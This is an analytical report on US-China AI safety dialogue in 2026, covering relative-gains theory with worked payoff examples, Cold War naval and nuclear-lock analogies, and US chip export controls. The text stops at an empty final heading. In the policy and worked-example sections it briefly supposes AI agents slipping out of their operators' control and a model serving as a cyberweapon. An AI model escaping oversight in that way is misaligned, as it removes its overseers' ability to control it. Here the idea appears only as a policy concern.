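# US-China cooperation on AI safety during the contest over AI chips

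## The talks so far and the terms they use

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and compete for first place. Since May 2026 their governments have also held talks on AI safety, meaning how to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of human control. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen, in southern China, and discussed keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended both policies in a television interview on 20 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he ranked the presidents' understanding on military AI among the main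 achievements of the trip and added that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China.

AI chips are processors built to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The number and quality of a developer's chips largely determine its compute, the amount of calculation it can use for a model. Compute matters most to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States restricts China's supply of chips through export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers or require a licence for it. In November 2026, the best AI chip that Chinese companies could buy under an American licence was the H200, a second-tier product of the US firm Nvidia. Bessent said they were ordering few of them because China is trying to build its own. Even so, Chinese laboratories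 are short of compute. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May that the laboratories' leaders had been open about the shortage for months and that some thought they might never catch up.

### The meetings since 2023

The official talks go back to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. They agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024).

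Those experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments described the exchange as constructive, though four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates had quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Then the official talks on AI stopped. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* puts the break at two years, counting from Geneva, though it lasted eighteen months if counted from Lima. Contact continued through Track II talks, which are unofficial talks between experts who do not represent their governments. American and Chinese delegations held one such dialogue, on the digital economy and AI, in October 2025. The participants agreed in a consensus text that AI poses risks no country can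 address alone, and recommended high-level negotiation over tariffs, rare earths and the Entity List, the US trade blacklist (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). On the last day of the dialogue, Trump and Xi met in South Korea, where the two governments reached a trade truce.

Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks.

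Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare Xi's state visit, and their teams continued the consultations in Washington until 23 September. China's Ministry of Commerce announced that the two sides had held the first session of the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At the Washington summit, which ended on 25 September, the presidents endorsed the dialogue and agreed to set up an incident channel through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. Trump told reporters the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he would rather not open American AI up to China while the United States was ahead, and estimated its lead at a year or more, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI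 safety channel* (2026).

Expectations for the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November were more specific. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", a remark that *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes. Bessent came back with an understanding that a human must take part in any major military decision. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems.

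It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate working session in November. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce had promised one by the end of the month, but the English-language press seems not to have reported it. Perhaps the two governments counted the presidents' meeting instead. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that the White House meant the presidents' November meeting when it referred to a next exchange. If so, the second round of the dialogue was part of an hour-long meeting in which Trump also wanted to discuss Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and American farm exports.

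Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and relations have soured a little. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* describes an American warning that companies could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they comply with US sanctions or export controls. China's Ministry of Commerce responded by accusing the US of double standards.

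### Why the talks resumed in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its capabilities. People in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions, before Trump's trip to China, about reviving the idea of an emergency line.

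Mythos changed the argument by making the danger concrete. In 2024 the Americans had wanted to discuss AI systems that escape their operators' control, but the Chinese delegates had treated this as largely theoretical. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought this was because Chinese officials cared about spreading AI through the economy and found talk of extreme risks at the frontier "a bit abstract". A model that can break into a bank is a much less abstract risk, and it would be as dangerous to Chinese banks as to American ones if criminals or terrorists obtained it. After the Beijing summit, Bessent said the new talks aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", a goal that two rival governments can share without trusting each other.

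The second change was in the White House. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it showed little interest and took a "far more laissez-faire" approach to AI. By May 2026, he said, that had "all changed in the past few weeks". Just before the Beijing trip, a senior administration official told reporters that the two countries should have a channel for discussing AI, as they do in other sensitive fields, but left its form open.

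The administration's view may not have moved far. In the same week, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance, because most of them believed in a race that only one country could win. Trump's later statements largely support Mehta's assessment. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of his summit with Xi he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these statements with Bessent's proposal, made the same week, that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. The two positions can be reconciled, because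 a government can want warning of emergencies abroad and still refuse any rule that would slow its own companies. Nothing the Trump administration has agreed to so far would slow them.

Mythos explains less on the Chinese side, since prominent Chinese figures had called for talks before the model appeared. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue. In Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Neither spoke for the government. Mythos still seems to have increased Chinese concern about AI risk. AI Safety in China reports that a May essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, cited the model as evidence that AI risk had become a global issue. Remler's impression was that Chinese technologists admired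 Mythos "to the point of despair", a reaction that reflects competition as much as concern about safety.

The diplomatic calendar probably helped too. The presidents had several meetings planned for 2026 and a truce to preserve. They needed results to announce at each summit, and a dialogue is easy to promise. In May Bessent named the planned talks on "AI protocols", trade and investment as the three most important achievements of the Beijing visit. The evidence that alarm over Mythos came first is mainly what officials told one newspaper, plus the judgement of Sullivan, who was out of office by then. Still, the timing and Bessent's choice of subject fit that explanation.

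### Who leads the talks

Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States and He Lifeng leads it for China. Both men already ran the trade negotiations. After the Beijing summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described two standing channels between the countries, one for diplomats and one for the economic and trade teams. The AI dialogue could have gone in the diplomatic channel, but the Chinese Ministry of Commerce places it under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism."

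The Geneva delegations had a different makeup. China's included officials from the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, and Remler came from the State Department. Yang Tao, a director-general-level official, co-chaired the talks (Zhang, 2024).

The change has raised the level of the talks. A vice premier and a treasury secretary can take a proposal straight to their presidents, and they meet regularly because they have to discuss trade. The September session took place during trade consultations that were going ahead anyway. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent is also the lead American official on relations with China as a whole, so a colleague is less likely to block an agreement he makes.

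But the same arrangement puts AI safety next to tariffs, rare earths and chips, so either side can trade one for another. On the American side, almost the same people handle safety and chips. The Commerce Department issued the chip rule of 16 November, but Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, directed and wrote it. Chinese negotiators who discuss safety with Bessent are therefore talking to one of the people responsible for the restrictions they most want him to lift.

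Another difficulty is that finance and trade officials do not test AI models or command armed forces. They will need help from people who do if the dialogue is to go beyond general principles. Military matters have a separate track, and at the Washington summit the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Even so, the Treasury secretary announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contained it.

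A breakdown in trade relations could also end the AI dialogue, but this has not happened so far. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new chip rule, which suggests that both governments can tolerate at least some friction, though in November the truce still had seven weeks left.

### "SI" in Washington, "AI" in Beijing

In their official documents from September, the US and Chinese governments use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both.

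| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Its topic | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
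| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. He considers it more accurate because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", and he has said that all US government documents will use it. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed on the term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Beijing's reply was polite but noncommittal. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline* said that China "respects the US side's wording", and Chinese officials kept writing "AI".

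Apart from the name, the two texts are nearly the same. The dates differ slightly, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Neither text defines the technology or what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough for a call. For the purposes of the dialogue, then, SI and AI mean the same thing.

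The new name is easy to misunderstand outside the talks, because AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean only a system far more capable than any human, which nobody has yet built. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, uses both senses in one article. It reports the Shenzhen understanding as an agreement on military SI, meaning the AI that armed forces already have. It later quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubts that humanity could stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. It also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants a ban on "artificial superintelligence" that would cover every chatbot in the country if the term were read in the White House's sense.

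## Why rivals cooperate at all, and what holds them back

By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' Washington meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A shared danger gives two governments a reason to work together, but they may still fail to. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about when rivals cooperate and what stops them.

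### Cooperation without harmony or trust

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, defined cooperation as mutual adjustment. Governments cooperate when they coordinate changes to their policies to take account of each other's wishes, and each then regards the other's policy as helping it reach its own goals. They need no such changes under harmony, because what each does for its own reasons already suits the other. Discord occurs when governments see each other's policies as obstacles and do not try to adjust them. Keohane concluded that cooperation arises only where policies actually or potentially conflict. A contest over chips therefore does not prove that cooperation on safety is impossible.

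This definition of cooperation is stricter than everyday usage. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, it protected Chinese banks as well as American ones, but it did not coordinate with Beijing, so the result was harmony rather than cooperation. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is harder to classify. It was cooperation if either army had to give up a plan to let a machine make a major decision; otherwise, the presidents only put an existing harmony into words. Neither government has published enough to settle the question.

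Trust is the expectation that the other side will keep its word even when it would gain by breaking it. States have little basis for trust because, as Oye (1985) pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, no authority above them can enforce their promises. They can still cooperate if each expects to lose more by cheating than by complying. Keohane cited crisis studies and experiments in which combining threats and rewards, under a variety of conditions, produced more cooperation than persuasion and good example alone.

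### The relative-gains objection

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that Keohane and like-minded scholars had underestimated how hard it is for states to cooperate. Grieco wrote as a realist, and realists expect states to put their own security first because nobody else will protect them. He argued that a state has to worry about relative gains as well as cheating. It may reject a deal that both sides would keep, and that would benefit it greatly, because its partner would gain more and could later use that advantage against it. Teaching material from the Open University applies this problem to China and the United States, which might give up gains in trade because each is concerned about the other's security position.

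Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted the realist starting point but argued that Grieco compared the two partners' gains with each other and neglected what would happen without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The risk of losing control over AI could give the US and China a similar reason to cooperate if both governments believe the risk is real, but the Chinese delegates in Geneva in 2024 largely did not.

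Two other replies used formal models. In Duncan Snidal's 1991 model, a state's payoff is its own gain minus a share of its rival's gain. Ebina (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative gains and the dynamics of international negotiation"), explains that the share reflects both envy and the threat that a stronger rival poses. Snidal found that concern for relative gains turns several standard situations into a prisoner's dilemma only when the share is high. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Snidal also found that the concern matters less as the number of states grows. This second finding hardly applies to frontier AI, because two countries dominate it and Snidal accepted that relative gains do obstruct cooperation between two states.

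Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, asked why states worry about relative gains. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but a state that gains more today may be able to attack tomorrow. Unequal deals fail when the losses from fighting would be small enough to make war a real option, and become possible again when those losses would be too great. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, concludes from this that scholars had confused cause and effect, because a state's sensitivity to relative gains results from its security situation, so a theory should explain it rather than assume it.

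Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) then debated the matter in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco thought Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but too narrow, because states have other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal offered a further proof that his result about larger numbers of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

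Miller would go further and drop the distinction. Following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, he argues that states bargain over goods they must divide, such as territory, so more for one always means less for the other. This argument fits a quota of chips well but a warning about a runaway AI system badly, because the country that receives the warning takes nothing from the one that sends it.

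### A worked example

Snidal's formula shows which safety deals the objection threatens. In it, each side values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times its rival's gain. A government with *k* = 0 ignores what its rival gets, while one with *k* = 1 dislikes each point its rival gains as much as it values a point of its own.

Suppose one country discovers that a widely used kind of AI agent can slip out of its operators' control, and warns the other. The warning is worth 5 points to each, because an accident in either country could spread to both. Each side subtracts *k* times its rival's gain from its own, so it values the deal at 5 − 5*k*, which is positive for any *k* below 1. Now suppose a country shares a safety technique that also makes models perform better. The giver gains 3 points from a safer rival, and the receiver gains 8. The giver values this deal at 3 − 8*k* and refuses it once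 *k* reaches 0.375. The receiver would still accept at that point, so whether the technique is shared depends on the giver.

Grieco had proposed a slightly different formula, which Lieshout discusses. It multiplies *k* by the gap between the two gains, so there is no penalty when the gains are equal.

| Deal | Gains | Own gain minus *k* × rival's gain | Own gain minus *k* × gap in rival's favour |
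|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a runaway agent | 5 and 5 | Passes if *k* is below 1 | Passes at any *k* |
| Technique that also improves performance | 3 to giver, 8 to receiver | Passes if *k* is below 0.375 | Passes if *k* is below 0.6 |

The formulas rank the deals in the same order, and a *k* of 0.6 in Grieco's corresponds exactly to 0.375 in Snidal's. Lieshout noticed that Grieco's formula is less strict than his written argument. If one state gains 25, the other gains 60, and *k* is 0.7, the first state still comes out ahead by 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. It would therefore sign the deal, though according to Grieco's written argument it should refuse.

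Even a deal that passes may take a long time to reach. Ebina simulated two governments that negotiate over many rounds, each choosing how tough a negotiator to send. Governments that ignored relative gains made about as much progress in one round as governments that gave them a weight of 0.9 made in ten. At a weight of 1, governments sent such tough negotiators that they made no progress. Below 1, patient governments eventually reached a good outcome, but they gained so little each round that Ebina doubted they would keep negotiating over security.

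### Repeated play and the risk of another quarrel

The example so far assumes both sides do what they agreed. Suppose they have promised to report serious AI accidents to each other and can either report or conceal them in each round. Each side gets 3 points if both report and 1 if both conceal. If only one reports, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. In a single round, each side scores higher by concealing, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

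Repetition can make honesty pay, an idea that Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, made famous. Assume that once one side conceals an accident, the other never reports again. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. Lasting honesty is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty does at least as well if

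*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5,

where T is the payoff from cheating an honest partner, R the reward when both cooperate and P the payoff when neither does.

A government with a weight of 0.7 therefore keeps its promise, since honesty is worth 10 points and cheating only 7.3. If each round also carries a 30 per cent chance that a quarrel over something else, such as Taiwan or tariffs, ends the talks, the effective weight falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and cheating becomes slightly more attractive than honesty. At a 25 per cent chance, the deal would survive. Real governments do not calculate like this, but the same reasoning applies to them. The risk of a quarrel can weaken a safety agreement before any quarrel breaks out, because neither side will give up much now for benefits that may never come.

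Political disputes have interrupted US-China safety talks before. In August 2022 China cancelled meetings between the two countries' armed forces on safety at sea because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The meetings did not resume until April 2024.

Concern for relative gains makes the problem worse. If each side also subtracts *k* times the rival's payoff from its own, the weight each must place on the future to keep cooperating rises from 0.5 to (2 + 3*k*)/(4 + *k*). At *k* = 0.375 that is about 0.71, so the government with a weight of 0.7 would cheat even without an outside quarrel. A long future also makes agreement harder to reach, because the terms matter more when they will last longer, and each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

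The arithmetic also assumes that each side knows the payoffs and notices cheating at once, and neither is likely in AI. If Trump is right that the United States leads by a year or more, American labs would teach more than they learned in most technical exchanges, and Washington would see itself as the giver in the 3-and-8 deal. If the gap is smaller, both sides might expect to learn roughly as much as they taught. Nobody can measure the lead precisely, and each government has reasons to misstate it.

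Private firms are a further complication, because the model treats each country as a single player. A company that reports an accident faces embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to others. It may also worry more about a competitor in the same city than about one in China. Miller makes a more basic objection, that repeated games assume players face the same choices every time. In world politics, one side may become strong enough to eliminate the other, leaving no next round. Some people in Washington hope AI will bring that kind of lead, so they give little weight to later rounds.

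### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes tried to force each other off course. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

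The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations. It barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships, and from shining searchlights into their bridges. The two navies also agreed to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger shipping, and to meet every year to review complaints. The agreement set no fixed minimum distance between ships and did not cover submerged submarines.

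Naval officers on both sides credited the agreement with making dangerous encounters rarer, although the general easing of tension in the 1970s probably contributed. The yearly reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. But the agreement could not prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters Moscow claimed.

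This is close to the 5-and-5 deal. Neither navy wanted to lose a ship or start a war by accident, and neither could learn from the rules how to build a better ship. A captain could also see at once when the other side broke them. The agreement survived the crises of 1979 and 1983, which suggests that a quarrel elsewhere need not end a safety arrangement. It may have survived because admirals ran it and had no trade or territory to bargain over. The AI dialogue lacks that separation from other bargaining, which matters for linkage, the practice of making one agreement depend on concessions in another.

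The method has worked less well between the United States and China. The two countries signed an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998, but it set up meetings, not detailed rules for captains and pilots. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died.

### American openness about locks on nuclear weapons

The second Cold War case concerns a technology called the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. At the end of 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. American engineers were then developing the lock, and on 6 June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered it for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe.

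The United States then told the Soviet Union about the locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech, and American officials hoped Moscow would adopt something similar. They disclosed the principle but kept the detailed designs secret. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks. How much the American example contributed is uncertain, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep their generals from firing without permission.

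The secrecy about designs fits the model. Knowing that such a lock exists, and roughly what it does, makes an unauthorised launch less likely in either country and doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A circuit diagram, however, might show a rival how American warheads work or how to defeat the lock. The United States told the Soviet Union the principle in 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. In the early 1990s, a calmer period, the Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China, a less dangerous rival, because it feared teaching Beijing too much about American weapons. The content of a disclosure may matter more than how hostile the two sides are, though two decisions are weak evidence.

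Even the principle of locking weapons had military value. A government that can lock its weapons can station more of them near the front, where it would otherwise fear losing control of them. Critics of cooperation on AI safety can similarly argue that better safeguards may encourage a rival to deploy systems it would have kept in the laboratory.

### Where AI differs

Governments owned the warships and nuclear weapons of the Cold War, but companies develop most frontier AI models and hold much of the knowledge about how those models fail. An admiral who signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement could order his captains to obey it, and Kennedy could decide what to disclose about the locks on American nuclear weapons. Bessent can promise Chinese officials an exchange on testing, but to deliver it he needs the companies' help or a law that compels them. Beijing has more power over its companies,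 though it also wants them to catch up.

AI also changes faster than ships do. The naval agreement took four years from proposal to signature, and its rules stayed useful because ships in 1980 still manoeuvred much as they had in 1972. The alarm over Mythos came only about two years after the Geneva talks. An agreement that describes today's models in detail may be out of date before the next summit. The speed of change also gives governments less reason to give up an advantage now for the sake of later cooperation, if they think the next few years will decide the contest.

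The biggest difference is that a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more destructive, while a method that makes an AI model follow its operator's instructions more reliably reduces the danger of accidents but also produces a better assistant or a better weapon. Much safety research therefore looks more like the 3-and-8 deal than the 5-and-5 one. Sharing the principle and withholding the design, as the United States did in 1962, works less well for AI when the principle is most of what a skilled laboratory needs. The approach can still be used for warnings and for some kinds of testing, where one side can describe a danger without explaining how to build the system that causes it.

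## The competition over chips, models and export controls

Concern about relative gains has shaped American policy on AI chips since October 2022. Washington lets Nvidia and its competitors sell some chips to China but blocks sales of those that would help Chinese developers most. It controls these sales through performance scores, licences and a blacklist of buyers. Until November 2026, it left Chinese companies largely free to rent restricted chips abroad.

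### How the controls work

The main score is total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated from the manufacturer's own performance figures. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives TPP as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length. In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of the work of training or running a model consists of these operations. The formula doubles the rate because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number.

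| Nvidia chip | Multiply-accumulates per second, 16-bit | TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 74 trillion | 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368 | Below the limits of 2023, but subject to a licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 494.75 trillion | 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832 | Possible with a licence |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 1,125 trillion | 2 × 1,125 × 16 = 36,000 | No licences available |

On paper, then, one B200 does the work of 2.3 H200s or 15 H20s.

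The rules of October 2023 restrict any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. They also restrict weaker chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because buyers could otherwise get round the limit by combining many small chips. These restrictions begin at a TPP of 2,400 if the density is at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fit just under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9.

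TPP leaves out memory, which matters a great deal when a chip runs a finished model because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters. The H20 fetches data from memory faster than the H100, which has more than six times its TPP. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 after all, along with any other chip with comparable memory speed or connections.

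The US government reviews some export licence applications with a presumption of denial, which makes approval rare, and others case by case. In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions and the B200 meets neither. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

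The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers rather than sales of particular chips. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the Commerce Department lists organisations that it finds to be acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters then need a licence to supply them, or cannot supply them at all. The telecoms company Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has been on the list since 2019. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with another name, so in September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls, suspended this rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of the trade truce.

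All these controls apply to the movement of goods, but a company can rent computing power without receiving a chip. The bureau had advised that providing computational capacity was a service outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies therefore rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power.

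### Policy from 2022 to early 2026

The Biden administration introduced the controls on 7 October 2022, covering both advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. Its stated aims included stopping China from improving "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making", according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). The first rule restricted chips based on both their processing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links, and sold them to China legally.

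A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls and ended those sales. Mondaq noted that the revision extended the controls to less capable chips and more countries. In December 2024, the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced new rules to make it harder for China to produce its own advanced chips for weapons and AI.

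Biden's last major step, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, was much broader. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it limited chip exports to most of the world and also controlled the parameters of certain advanced closed models. It sorted more than 100 countries into tiers, and both they and the chipmakers objected. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before it was due to take effect, and promised a replacement (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*), which took eighteen months.

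The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, the combined score of 758 H200s or 334 B200s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP, so supplying chips to such a data centre for a project of that size would require a licence.

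Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips across several sites. A Malaysian data centre that rents 700 H200s to a Chinese company provides 11.1 million TPP and needs no licence on this ground. If the company rents another 100 at a linked site in Thailand, the total reaches 12.7 million and the operator must apply for a licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers intermediaries that rent the chips themselves and train or provide models for Chinese companies.

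The restrictions apply to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Chip sellers must collect evidence of how a data centre screens its customers and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the seller is presumed to have known of the forbidden use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping.

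The limit also applies to existing contracts. Data centres that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or stop, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exclusion covers computing that serves only a commercial recommender system, the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees, but the company must file a notice to use it.

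A separate provision addresses smuggling by requiring a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department considers diversion from these countries more likely than usual. Shipments to about 40 other countries already needed one, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also sets a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

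Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if the department receives monthly reports on the transactions. Microsoft can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence. The exemption does not cover remote access, so Microsoft would still need permission to rent more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company.

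The rule leaves a large gap because it covers only chips that have left the United States. A Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in data centres in Virginia or Texas without breaking it. American investigators can easily reach those data centres, which may explain why the officials who drafted the rule worried more about Malaysia.

The legal basis could also be a weakness. The bureau now says that a 2023 provision already prohibited sales to data centres whose main users are Chinese companies, although it had advised that renting out computing power was unregulated. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. A company facing a penalty for past rentals would have a good argument that it relied on the government's advice.

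In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned in November and has since returned. Domestic politics may therefore explain the timing better than the talks with China do, though the loophole had been public knowledge for years.

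The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make the rule "a pretty big shift". The department has warned of penalties, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But it reviews licence applications case by case, so a later administration, or this one after a good summit, could approve many of them without changing the rule. That discretion makes the controls easy to use in bargaining, including in any trade of chips for safety commitments.

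### Beijing's response and its hold on minerals

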